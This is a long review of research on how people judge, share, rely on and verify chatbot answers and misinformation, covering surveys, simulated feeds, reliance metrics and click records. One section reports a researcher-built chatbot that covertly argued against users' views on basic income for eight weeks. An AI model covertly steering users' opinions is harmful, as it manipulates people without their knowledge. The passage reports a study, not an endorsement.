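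*The Social Media Context Interferes with Truth Discernment* (Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether just asking people if they would share a headline affects how well they judge its accuracy. The study showed 3,157 Americans true and false headlines about politics and COVID-19. Some participants only rated accuracy, some only said whether they would share each headline, and some did both. Those who answered the sharing question first were 35% worse at telling true headlines from false ones than those who only rated accuracy, according to MIT News' *On social media platforms, more sharing means less caring about accuracy*. Those who answered it second were 18% worse. The sharing question could affect accuracy ratings that came before it because participants saw a series of headlines and would soon have expected the question.

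The researchers considered two explanations. People might adjust their accuracy ratings to fit what they had just said they would share, or thinking about sharing might distract them and make their ratings noisier. The results favoured distraction. In the commentary *Social media*, Reyna (2023) points out that people must still be able to tell true from false, since the ability reappears when the sharing question is removed.

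This is a problem for any study that collects both measures from the same people. Nahar and colleagues protected their sharing results by putting the buttons first, but Epstein and colleagues found that this order also has a drawback. *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword*, a survey experiment in Britain, Germany and Italy, lists the same effect among its limitations. Researchers can avoid the effect by putting each question to a separate group, but then they can't tell whether the people who believe an error are the ones who would share it.

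It isn't clear that the effect carries over to chatbot answers. If it did, and nothing else had changed, people should have been worse at telling true answers from errors in the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, which had a share button, than in the follow-up, which had none. They were better in 2024, but the follow-up also used newer models, whose errors may have been harder to spot. The share button could therefore have distracted people in 2024, with the change of models hiding the effect.

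Epstein and colleagues' result also matters more for social networks than for chatbots. People scrolling through a network can share any post they see, so an experiment that asks only about accuracy probably makes them look better at telling true posts from false ones than they are. Someone who asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg probably isn't thinking about sharing the answer.

### Competing posts, likes and other people's opinions

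In *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders*, 1,524 American social media users scrolled through a simulated newsfeed in which most of the posts were not news. They could share a post, like it, do both or move on. They shared false headlines most, followed by true headlines, political posts that were not news, and non-political posts. The order was reversed for likes.

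False news was the least liked material in the feed but the most shared, so a researcher who counted only one of the two would misjudge how engaging it was. Adding them together as "engagement" would hide the pattern. Nahar and colleagues found a weaker form of this pattern with AI answers, where answers with errors lost many likes but few shares.

In the study by Mosleh and colleagues, people shared false headlines less than true ones, both in the survey and on Twitter. A crowded feed might reverse that pattern, but these results can't show whether the feed or the choice of headlines made the difference, because the two studies used different headlines and the newsfeed experiment had no group that saw its headlines one at a time.

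The same experiment includes a cleaner test of attention. Some participants saw purple borders around the news posts and a prompt to think about accuracy. The borders made people share and like more news posts, both true and false, and engage less with other posts. Showing a headline alone on the screen draws even more attention to it than a border does. One-at-a-time surveys should therefore exaggerate how often people share news, but this result doesn't suggest that they distort the gap between sharing of true and false news.

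Social rewards seem to affect how much true information people share relative to false. On most platforms, a false post can earn as many likes as a true one. *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* reports six experiments with 951 participants in which social rewards and punishments depended on whether a post was true. Participants then shared a higher proportion of true information, and a statistical model of their decisions suggested that they gave more weight to evidence that helped them tell true from false. Years of rewards for being funny or shocking might therefore have the opposite effect, partly by building habits that people no longer think about. Surveys without likes leave out the rewards, although participants still bring their habits with them.

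Other people's reactions can also change belief. *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility* reports five studies in simulated environments, which linked signs of other people's opinions to how reliable participants thought misinformation was. Participants' impression of how many people agreed mediated this link.

How much rewards and reactions matter for AI errors depends on what people do with the answer. Friends don't see a thumbs-up given in a chatbot, so a survey leaves out little in that case. But when someone sends a screenshot to the family group chat, relatives may laugh or correct the error, and a survey doesn't capture those reactions.

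### How simulated feeds work

Researchers have built simulated social networks to restore some of these features while keeping control of the material. The Misinformation Game, a free example, shows mock posts either one per page or in a scrolling feed. Researchers use a spreadsheet to set each post's text and picture, its account's name and follower count, its starting number of likes and shares, and any comments. Participants can like, dislike, share, flag or comment.

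The simulation can also respond to what participants do. Each participant has a follower count and a credibility score, and the researcher decides how each action changes them. For example, liking a false post could bring new followers but lower the credibility score, which creates a conflict between being popular and being right. In *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* (Prike, Butler and Ecker, 2024), 415 participants used a simulation with credibility scores. They saw the scores of other accounts, and their own scores changed as they engaged with true and false posts.

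But the followers are invented, and participants know it. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Outer Limits* that the main weakness of such simulations may be that participants' real friends never see what they do, so sharing carries no risk to their reputation. The artificial feel may matter less, they argue, since people can find the simulations engaging.

Mao and colleagues' own system, also called Outer Limits, works inside the real Reddit. Participants install a browser extension that replaces the text, pictures and comments of chosen posts and leaves the rest of the page unchanged. When they vote or comment, the page responds normally, but the extension sends the action to the researchers instead of Reddit. In a test with 219 people, those who saw altered posts were not significantly more likely to notice anything odd than those who saw genuine ones, even when the researchers had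 warned them that posts might have been altered. However, the test used only two posts and could rule out only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

| | One-at-a-time survey | Simulated feed | Outer Limits | Live network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other posts compete for attention | No | Usually | Partly | Yes |
| Other people's reactions | Rarely shown | Invented | Invented or real | Real |
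| Consequences for the participant | None | Changes to a made-up score | None | Real |
| Friends see what the participant does | No | No | No | Yes |
| Researcher controls the exact wording | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seldom |

Outer Limits reproduces the look of the platform but not the audience, because hiding false posts from other users also hides the participant's actions from them. Only experiments on a live network include that audience.

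### Eight weeks with a chatbot

Short experiments also can't show what happens over weeks of ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured the difference directly by running a long field experiment and a conventional survey experiment on people from the same sample.

The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search and a phone version, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic could come up naturally. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

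Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation in the survey experiment moved it by 21 points (17 to 25). On a finer scale built from three questions, the survey experiment's effect was about ten times as large, at 0.36 standard deviations compared with 0.034.

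Part of the gap arose because the message often didn't reach people. After five weeks only a third of the covert group had received it, so the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40% of the group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations among people the message did reach, which is twice the overall figure but only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Poor delivery therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the gap, and a factor of about five remains.

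The covert message was also weaker. The sentences naming basic income came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing may also have contributed, since the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while someone in the covert group might have read the argument weeks earlier. But forgetting probably doesn't explain most of the difference. In a side test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later.

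The researchers said survey experiments could understate the risk because a familiar chatbot that repeats itself for weeks might be more persuasive than a stranger in a survey. But weekly surveys showed no clear sign of the effect building up.

The experiment was about persuasion, so the tenfold gap should not be applied to errors. A chatbot with a hidden agenda can promote it only when a relevant topic comes up, but a chatbot can make an error in answering any question. The finding about weak messages may apply better to errors. Many AI errors are a single wrong detail in a long answer to a question about something else. A lab study that shows the error in two or three sentences and asks for a rating draws far more attention to it than it would normally get.

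### The defenders' reply

Researchers who defend surveys can accept nearly all of this argument. A feature missing from a survey matters only if it changes the result someone wants to use, and many features may change only how much people share.

To show that a survey mismeasures discernment, critics need evidence that the setting affects the sharing of true and false items differently. The share rates in the 2024 experiment were 15% for true answers and 11% for badly wrong ones. If having real friends as an audience put people off sharing nine times out of ten, whatever the answer, those rates would drop to 1.5% and 1.1%. The survey would overstate how often people share, but the ratio between the two rates would stay the same. If the audience also made people hold back answers they doubted, and the rate for errors dropped to 0.4%, the survey would also make people look less discerning than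 they are.

The evidence is mixed by that standard. The purple borders raised engagement with both true and false news, so they support only the weaker complaint, which is about how much people engage. Thinking about sharing changed how well people told true news from false, and so did rewards for truth. Those results support the critics, but they come from online experiments, so a critic who relies on them has to accept that such experiments can show how a setting affects people.

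The wording of survey questions also matters, and it affects answers about sharing more than answers about belief. In *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes*, Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues compared five common ways of asking about headlines, including how accurate, manipulative or reliable they were, among 2,622 Americans, and got similar answers. In *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions*, Bell and Buchner (2024) noticed that researchers usually ask about accuracy "to the best of your knowledge" but ask whether people "would consider" sharing. When they worded the sharing question like the accuracy question, participants became more discerning about what they would share. Changing the wording of the accuracy question made no such difference. Some of the apparent carelessness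 of sharing therefore comes from how the question is worded, and a more realistic feed would not remove it if researchers kept the same wording.

More realistic studies also have drawbacks. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* notes that researchers can't easily tell from social network data whether people thought a post was accurate, which makes survey experiments a key tool for studying how belief and sharing differ. Researchers can use a browser extension to reorder the posts in a person's live feed, but feeds differ, so no two participants see the same material. Live experiments can also involve people who never agreed to take part. Mao and colleagues cite a case in which researchers posted undisclosed AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum without consulting the community, whose moderators objected.

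One compromise is to survey people during their daily lives. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, for example, 110 students at the University of Konstanz in Germany answered repeated short surveys about news in 2024. This restores everyday time pressure and distractions, but people still have to stop and answer a question.

Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, see networks such as Bluesky as a better compromise, because they let outsiders build their own apps, feeds and moderation services. Researchers can change one of these for real users without the company's cooperation. The main commercial chatbots offer nothing comparable, so Velez and colleagues built their own. A similar service could record whether people copied or forwarded wrong answers. Planting errors would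 mean misleading people about their health or money for weeks, so researchers would have to wait for the chatbot to make its own errors and then find them in thousands of real conversations.

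## The case that rating an answer is not the same as relying on it

Some researchers argue that an accuracy rating can measure the wrong thing even if a survey copies a chatbot's screen exactly, includes real-life distractions and runs for months. Participants are still judging answers, which people rarely open a chatbot to do. They want to choose a car, word an email or find out whether a rash needs a doctor, and they read the answer with that task in mind.

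Blanchard and colleagues, who reviewed experiments in which people used AI to get something done, cite deception research that found people seldom consider whether they are hearing the truth unless something prompts them. A survey question about accuracy is such a prompt, so someone who rates a false answer 2 out of 5 for accuracy might have acted on the same answer at work without questioning it. Ratings can also overstate reliance, because someone who rates a false answer 4 out of 5 might have looked it up before spending money on it.

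### From skepticism to reliance

Blanchard and colleagues keep skepticism, verification and reliance apart because one step need not lead to the next.

Suppose a hotel's chatbot tells a guest that she can cancel for free until Friday, when the real deadline is Wednesday. She may never doubt the answer, or she may doubt it but be too busy to check. She may check, find an old page that also says Friday, and feel surer. Or she may find the right deadline and still wait until Friday, because she expects the hotel to honour what its chatbot told her. She relies on the error in all four cases, but for different reasons. She may also avoid the error without noticing it, for instance because she ignores what chatbots tell her and phones reception.

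Experiments have found some of these breaks. Blanchard and colleagues cite one by Spearing and colleagues, in which a message discrediting AI as a source made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims. In another, by Liu and colleagues, 77 people worked on quizzes, article summaries and travel plans with a chatbot whose answers contained false information that the researchers had planted. One of the habits that distinguished the people who over-relied most was accepting the false information despite hesitating over it.

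Few researchers observe the steps separately. Blanchard and colleagues class all 18 studies in their summary table as examining reliance, six as also examining verification and two as also examining skepticism. None examines all three. Many of these experiments test something, such as a warning or a link, that should make people doubt an answer or help them check it. But the researchers usually record only the final decision and infer from it whether people doubted or checked the answer.

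Whether people follow an answer doesn't reliably show how they judged it. If a warning makes people follow fewer wrong answers, they may be checking more, or just rejecting more answers, right or wrong. If the warning has no effect, people may have ignored it, or they may have become suspicious but found no easy way to check. A company would need a different fix in each case.

People can also become skeptical either because something in the answer looks odd, such as a contradiction, or because they know that chatbots often get a certain kind of content wrong, such as citations or policy details. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that tested the second cause by comparing topics. Warren and colleagues, whose experiment is not among the 18, did compare topics and found more skepticism about medicine, but people may doubt medical answers because the stakes are high rather than because they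 expect more errors.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Reliance is not bad in itself, since most people use a chatbot because its answers are often right. Researchers therefore count two kinds of mistake:

over-reliance = the chance that a person follows the AI, given that it is wrong

under-reliance = the chance that a person rejects the AI, given that it is right

Two people can give an assistant the same trust rating but rely on it differently. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 100 answers to yes-or-no questions from the same assistant, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. Both rate their trust in it as 4 out of 5. Ana follows almost every answer, but Ben goes with his own judgment whenever an answer surprises him.

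| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | 4 out of 5 | 4 out of 5 |
| Wrong answers followed | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Right answers rejected | 8 of 80 | 32 of 80 |
| Over-reliance | 90% | 10% |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 40% |
| Wrong decisions in total | 26 | 34 |

Ben catches nearly every error and still makes more wrong decisions than Ana, because he throws away so many right answers. The total depends on how often the AI is wrong:

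wrong decisions = (share of answers that are wrong × over-reliance) + (share that are right × under-reliance)

If half the answers were wrong and neither changed their habits, Ana would get 50 of the 100 decisions wrong and Ben would get 25 wrong. An experiment with that many errors would make Ben look like the better user, though Ana does better with the assistant they actually have.

Following a wrong answer also doesn't prove that the AI caused the mistake, since the person might have already believed the same thing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews the ways researchers deal with this. One is to ask for a decision before showing the AI's advice, then look only at cases where the person started out right and the AI was wrong. Suppose someone follows 16 of 20 wrong answers, but had already chosen the same wrong option in 12 of the 20 cases and the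 right one in the other eight. Over-reliance is 80% by the simple definition but 50% by this one, because the person switched from right to wrong in four of those eight cases. Some researchers instead define over-reliance as the number of such switches divided by all the cases where the person and the AI first disagreed, including those where the AI was right. Percentages from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

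### Ratings and decisions in the same experiment

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether people's opinions of an AI predict how well they decide with its help. They showed people 24 photographs of meals along with the output of a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One group of 183 people did a proxy task, an artificial task that stands in for the real one. These participants saw how much fat each meal contained and predicted what the AI would say about it. In a second experiment, 102 people did the real task and decided for themselves whether fat made up more than a given percentage of each meal's nutrients. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation.

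Half of the explanations showed four similar meals with known fat content, and the other half listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the proxy task (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust when making real decisions (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Right decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

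People trusted one kind of explanation more in the proxy task and the other more when making real decisions. Those making real decisions were worse at catching errors with the explanation they trusted more, with over-reliance of 52% compared with 37%. Performance in the proxy task didn't reveal this difference, since people predicted the AI equally well with both kinds of explanation. The trust ratings from the proxy task did favour the explanation that led to less over-reliance, but probably by luck. The differences in trust are small, about a quarter of a point or less, though Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

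The researchers attribute the reversal to effort. Predicting an AI's decision requires studying its explanation, whereas someone judging a meal can glance at the recommendation and move on. A follow-up was consistent with this account. Eleven people made the real decisions while explaining their reasoning aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as most people in the proxy task had. Talking may have made them pay the kind of attention the proxy task demands.

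The same problem arises with chatbots that answer in prose. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to imagine running a delivery service and to choose between pairs of SUVs. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used a conventional search engine, and 51 used a tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered questions directly. The first four choices were easy for the tool. In the fifth, it tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomiest car look like the smallest.

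People using the AI tool took about half as long as those using the search engine and enjoyed the experience more, rating it 4.41 out of 5 compared with 3.10. The two groups were about equally accurate on the easy choices, but on the fifth choice, 47% of the AI group chose the right car, compared with 93% of the search group. Yet both groups rated the reliability of their results about the same.

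Even the 47% makes people look less reliant on the tool than they were, because 24 of them had worded their question in a way that produced a right answer. All 24 chose the right car, and all 27 who got a wrong answer chose the wrong one, so over-reliance on the fifth choice was 100%. The reliability ratings were reasonable, since participants gave them at the end of a session in which the tool had mostly been right. But a rating of the whole session can't show what people do with the one answer that is wrong.

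A second experiment, with 120 people and an older model, tested colouring the tool's numbers according to how confident the model was in them. On the hard choice, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% when doubtful numbers were red, and 58% when confident ones were also green. Reliability ratings barely differed, at 4.1, 3.8 and 4.0. Nahar and colleagues had found the reverse in 2024, when a warning lowered accuracy ratings but left sharing unchanged. A treatment can evidently change either opinions or behaviour without changing the other.

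Spatharioti and colleagues could also see that the colours worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people whose first question asked for the full comparison, 15 of the 31 who saw the colours asked a useful follow-up, compared with 2 of the 19 who didn't. This falls short of verification, because they were asking the same tool again. Asking again also helped more than it would in ordinary use. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one about the hard choice, so a second attempt was likely to give the correct answer.

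### Explanations and sources

The clearest case of ratings and reliance diverging comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered each question, and half its answers were wrong. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants chose their own final answer and rated how well Theta had justified its answer.

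| What came with Theta's answer | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Justification rating of wrong answers (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 33% | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 83% | 22% | 5.51 |
| Sources | 68% | 27% | 3.90 |
| Both | 77% | 20% | 5.44 |

Adding an explanation to a wrong answer nearly doubled its rating but raised over-reliance by less than 5 percentage points. Adding sources raised the rating by more than a point but lowered over-reliance by 10 percentage points. Someone who saw only the ratings would have expected sources to make people follow wrong answers more often.

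These over-reliance figures exaggerate Theta's influence. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so many participants probably leaned towards the wrong answer before Theta gave it. When Theta gave only an answer, participants agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The differences between rows are more informative, because the questions were the same for every version of Theta's answers.

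The best design depends on how often the AI errs. Half the answers in this study were wrong, and sources alone led to the fewest wrong decisions, 47% compared with 52% for explanations alone. If the same rates held for a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, explanations alone would lead to fewer wrong decisions, 25% compared with 29% for sources alone. This is because explanations persuade people of right answers as well as wrong ones, and most of that chatbot's answers would be right.

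Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Four of each person's eight questions came with links, and participants got 60% of these questions right when they opened a link, compared with 49% when they didn't. More careful people may be more likely to click, so this gap doesn't show how much clicking helps. Checking can also fail, since participants who opened a link still got 40% of the questions wrong, although the sources were mostly accurate.

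Three of Theta's wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. For example, Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. Participants still agreed with these answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Here the ratings moved in the same direction as behaviour, falling from 5.59 to 5.13. Ratings may therefore be a better guide to the effect of visible flaws than to the effect of features that make an answer look thorough.

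### When users write the question

Nahar and colleagues wrote the prompts in all their rating experiments. Real users have to choose what to ask and what to mention, and the quality of the answer depends on what they choose. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) showed how much these choices can matter.

The study's 1,298 participants, all in Britain, read medical scenarios and were asked to imagine having the symptoms at home. For each scenario, they chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine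 or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and were worse at naming a condition.

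The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below what they achieved alone. In 16 of a sample of 30 conversations, the user's first message left out important details, and the user supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Small differences in wording could also greatly change a model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

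Participants then failed to use much of what the models got right. Fewer than 34.5% of them named a relevant condition, so in about half or more of the conversations that contained one, the participant must have left it out. The correct suggestions were hard to pick out, so this may not be under-reliance, though it looks like it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. The conditions participants listed were correct 39% of the time, only slightly more often than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

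An experiment that asked people to rate the models' answers to the full scenarios would have missed nearly all of this, because participants would have seen answers to questions that a typical user never manages to ask. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

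The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask users better questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether users would benefit. Participants were healthy people reading about someone else's headache. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it less well.

### What task-based experiments repair

Defenders of lab research can point out that every experiment in this argument took place in a lab or online. Buçinca, Spatharioti, Kim, Bean and their colleagues found that opinions and decisions differ by giving people a task and recording the result, without needing a live platform. If ratings are the problem, researchers can stop relying on them and pay people for right answers, so that mistakes cost participants money.

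Other researchers have made such tasks more natural. In NIM's *How generative AI is transforming consumer decision making*, 1,503 Americans had to pick the best of three smartphones or theme parks according to set criteria. The researchers assigned them either ChatGPT or Google but also let them visit other websites, and a custom browser recorded where they went and how long they took. An experiment like this can record whether people verify an answer as well as whether they rely on it, because they are free to check it elsewhere.

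The argument against ratings also has a gap, because none of the four research teams asked people how accurate a particular answer was and then checked whether the same people used it. Participants instead rated their trust in the AI, their experience, the reliability of a whole session or the quality of a justification. Perceived accuracy might predict reliance better than these ratings do. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants could not search for themselves, so choosing Theta's answer was nearly the same as saying it was probably true. The difference between believing an answer and relying on it should grow when people can check elsewhere, have something to lose or can manage without an answer.

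Few task-based experiments include those conditions. Raees and Papangelis found 22 peer-reviewed studies, published up to 2025, that measured appropriate reliance by whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. Twenty used crowd workers or other lay people, and seven simulated the AI. Most of the tasks had fixed right answers, such as identifying a bird or predicting someone's income. Over-reliance is easy to count in such tasks, but a student who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph and rewrites half of it has neither followed nor rejected it. Most of the experiments also measured one-off interactions, so they could not show how reliance changes as people get used to an assistant.

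In 20 of the 22 studies, at least some participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. Researchers need that first decision to tell whether the advice changed a participant's mind or only matched it, but many people ask a chatbot because they have no answer yet. The procedure may also make people more careful. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to commit to a decision before seeing a computer's recommendation. Studies that use this procedure may therefore underestimate over-reliance in ordinary use.

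Real incentives are rarer than the defence implies. The studies by Buçinca, Kim, Bean and their respective colleagues all paid participants a flat fee. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an earlier version of the SUV paper, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues report that they paid no bonus for good decisions in either experiment. The lack of incentives probably matters, because Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people follow wrong advice less when a right answer is worth much more to them. They contrast the stakes of avoiding an unprofessional email to one's boss with those of judging the mood of a tweet.

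Even with a bonus for right answers, participants don't have to live with what they choose. Someone who picks the wrong SUV in an experiment loses a dollar at most. A real buyer would have the car for years, and would probably go to see it before paying, fold down the seats and notice how much space there was.

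## Whether people check AI answers as often as they say

A car buyer can check an AI tool's answer about an SUV's seats by folding them down. If most people made such checks whenever an answer mattered, AI errors would do much less harm than the experiments on over-reliance suggest. Asking people how often they check is the easiest way to find out, but their answers may be unreliable. Checking takes effort, and in the Hungarian study of data donation, what people said poorly predicted whether they would make an effort.

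### What people say about checking

The Reuters Institute, which studies journalism at the University of Oxford, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries, including Argentina, Japan and the United States, in June and July 2025. The survey, published in *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), included questions about the AI-written answers that search engines now put above their results. Just over half of respondents had seen one in the past week. Among people who had seen such answers, 33% said they always or often click the links in them, 37% sometimes, and 28% rarely or never. Half said they trusted the answers, and many said they check them elsewhere when the subject is health or politics.

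People who get news from chatbots say they click even more often. Among them, 42% said they always or often click through to the original source, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The best-known figure is only 4%, but it is a share of all respondents, and only 9% of them used chatbots for news. It comes from the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its Digital News Report, which covered 27 countries and territories. The equivalent figures for search engines and social media were 19% and 17%.

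Chatbot users who click through are not always checking the answer. Of those who click through, 51% told the Reuters Institute they want more detail, and 44% said they want to verify facts, a figure given in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*. Respondents could give both reasons.

Other surveys give lower figures for clicking. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, cites a British survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click on links. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey for a publishers' association, whose members lose money when people don't click.

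In May 2025, before their experiment with confidence labels, Warren and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults who used an AI system at least once a month about every kind of checking. 947 people said they verify chatbot answers sometimes but not always, 39 said they never do, and 14 said they always do. The most common methods were searching online for more information, reading the sources the chatbot gave, and seeing what other people had said about the topic. More than half said they check to be sure of the facts for themselves, and about as many said they check before sharing information with others.

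Those respondents had reason to check, since 81% said they had received a false or inaccurate answer in the past 30 days. But on average they neither agreed nor disagreed with the statement "I assume that AI responses are accurate unless proven otherwise". People who said they check "some of the time" might check every other answer or might have checked only once.

The answers also depend heavily on the question. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) asked chatbot users "What kinds of outputs do you always verify?" and let them choose more than one answer. Factual content was the most common choice, at 68%, and only 8.5% said they rarely verify. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 1.4% said they always verify. The samples differ, and someone who always verifies facts may not verify everything else. Even so, asking people what they always verify assumes that they always verify something,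 which probably encourages them to say so.

### Clicks in browsing records

Browsing records show a much lower rate of clicking. In March 2025, 900 American adults let an app record the address of every web page they visited. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published that July, covers the 68,879 different Google searches they made. Of these, 12,593 (18%) produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of their visits to those pages.

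The app did not record what was on the screen, so the researchers reran every search in April and saved the results, including up to three sources from each summary. They then compared these links with the next page each person visited. If a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, they counted a visit to it as a click on the summary, which would make the 1% too high.

To compare this with the survey, suppose that 33% of these users always or often clicked, as in the six countries. Suppose also that "always or often" meant half the time, that nobody else ever clicked, and that everyone searched equally often. The share of visits with a click would then be

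0.33 × 0.5 = 0.165

or about 16%. To bring that down to 1%, the people who say they always or often click would have to do so about once in 33 visits. Or they could click half the time but make only 2% of the searches, despite being a third of the users. Neither fits the ordinary meaning of their answer.

The survey and the records are not strictly comparable, though. The survey covered six countries and any search engine, whereas the records cover only Americans using Google a few months earlier. The survey figure is also based on people who remembered seeing an AI answer, and they may pay more attention to such answers than other users.

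A more important difference is that the 33% is a share of people and the 1% is a share of visits. A few heavy searchers who never click can lower the second figure a lot. People may also base their answers on the searches they remember. Someone who reads the sources whenever they look up a symptom may sincerely say they click often, because they have forgotten the forty searches they did that week for opening hours and spellings.

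Pew's method could have missed clicks, too. Anyone who opened a fourth source would not count as having clicked the summary, and search results change, so a page that someone clicked in March may not have been in the results the researchers saved in April. An experiment gives some idea of how many clicks Pew might have missed. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who used the Chrome browser on a computer and logged their clicks directly for up to two weeks in January and February 2026. When Google showed an AI summary, participants clicked an average of 0.38 ordinary results per search, whereas Pew recorded a click on an ordinary result in only 8% of visits to pages with a summary.

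Part of that gap arises because one search can lead to several clicks, and because Agarwal and Sen did not include phones. But even if all of it came from Pew's undercounting, and Pew missed clicks on the summaries' own links at the same rate, about four in five, the true figure would be 5%, still less than a third of the 16% in the calculation.

People can also check a summary without clicking its links, by running another search or going straight to a site they trust. In Pew's data, after seeing a page with a summary, people clicked a link in the summary 1% of the time, clicked an ordinary result 8% of the time and ended their browsing session 26% of the time. After the remaining visits, about 65%, they went to another Google page or a different site. Some of those visits must have been checks, but the equivalent share for pages without a summary was about 69%, so people were no more likely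 to look elsewhere when an AI had written the answer.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the same records in more detail. People still clicked less and ended more sessions on pages with a summary after the researchers controlled for the length and form of the query and for differences between users. The researchers say this can't show that the summaries were the cause, because Google may show summaries for questions that need less reading anyway.

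Agarwal and Sen used a browser extension to hide the summaries from a randomly chosen group, so they could test whether the summaries caused people to click less. Participants clicked 0.61 ordinary results per search without a summary and 0.38 with one, a reduction of about 38%. In an abstract from July, Agarwal (2026) puts the reduction at 39.8%. The summaries did not change how many searches people made, so people did not make up for the lost clicks by searching again. Hiding the summaries did not make people less satisfied with their searches. Most users apparently didn't feel that clicking less meant giving up a chance to catch errors, or didn't mind.

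The surveys may be more accurate about who clicks than about how often. Younger respondents in the six countries were more likely to say they click through, and Agarwal and Sen found some evidence that the summaries reduce clicking more among older users. This is weak support, because Agarwal and Sen measured how much the summaries changed clicking on ordinary results, while the survey asked about links in the summaries.

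### Watching people use sources

Browsing records include many searches whose answers nobody would bother to check. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving people questions worth checking and recording what they open.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to study answers from nine AI systems and judge their accuracy. They recorded how often students hovered over a reference, which often brings up a preview, and how often they clicked one. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Yet students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references.

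Twelve students are too few to support a precise figure. The researchers had told them to judge accuracy, which should have made them check more than usual. But the students had nothing to lose by being wrong, and they may have known enough about some questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, to judge the answers without checking.

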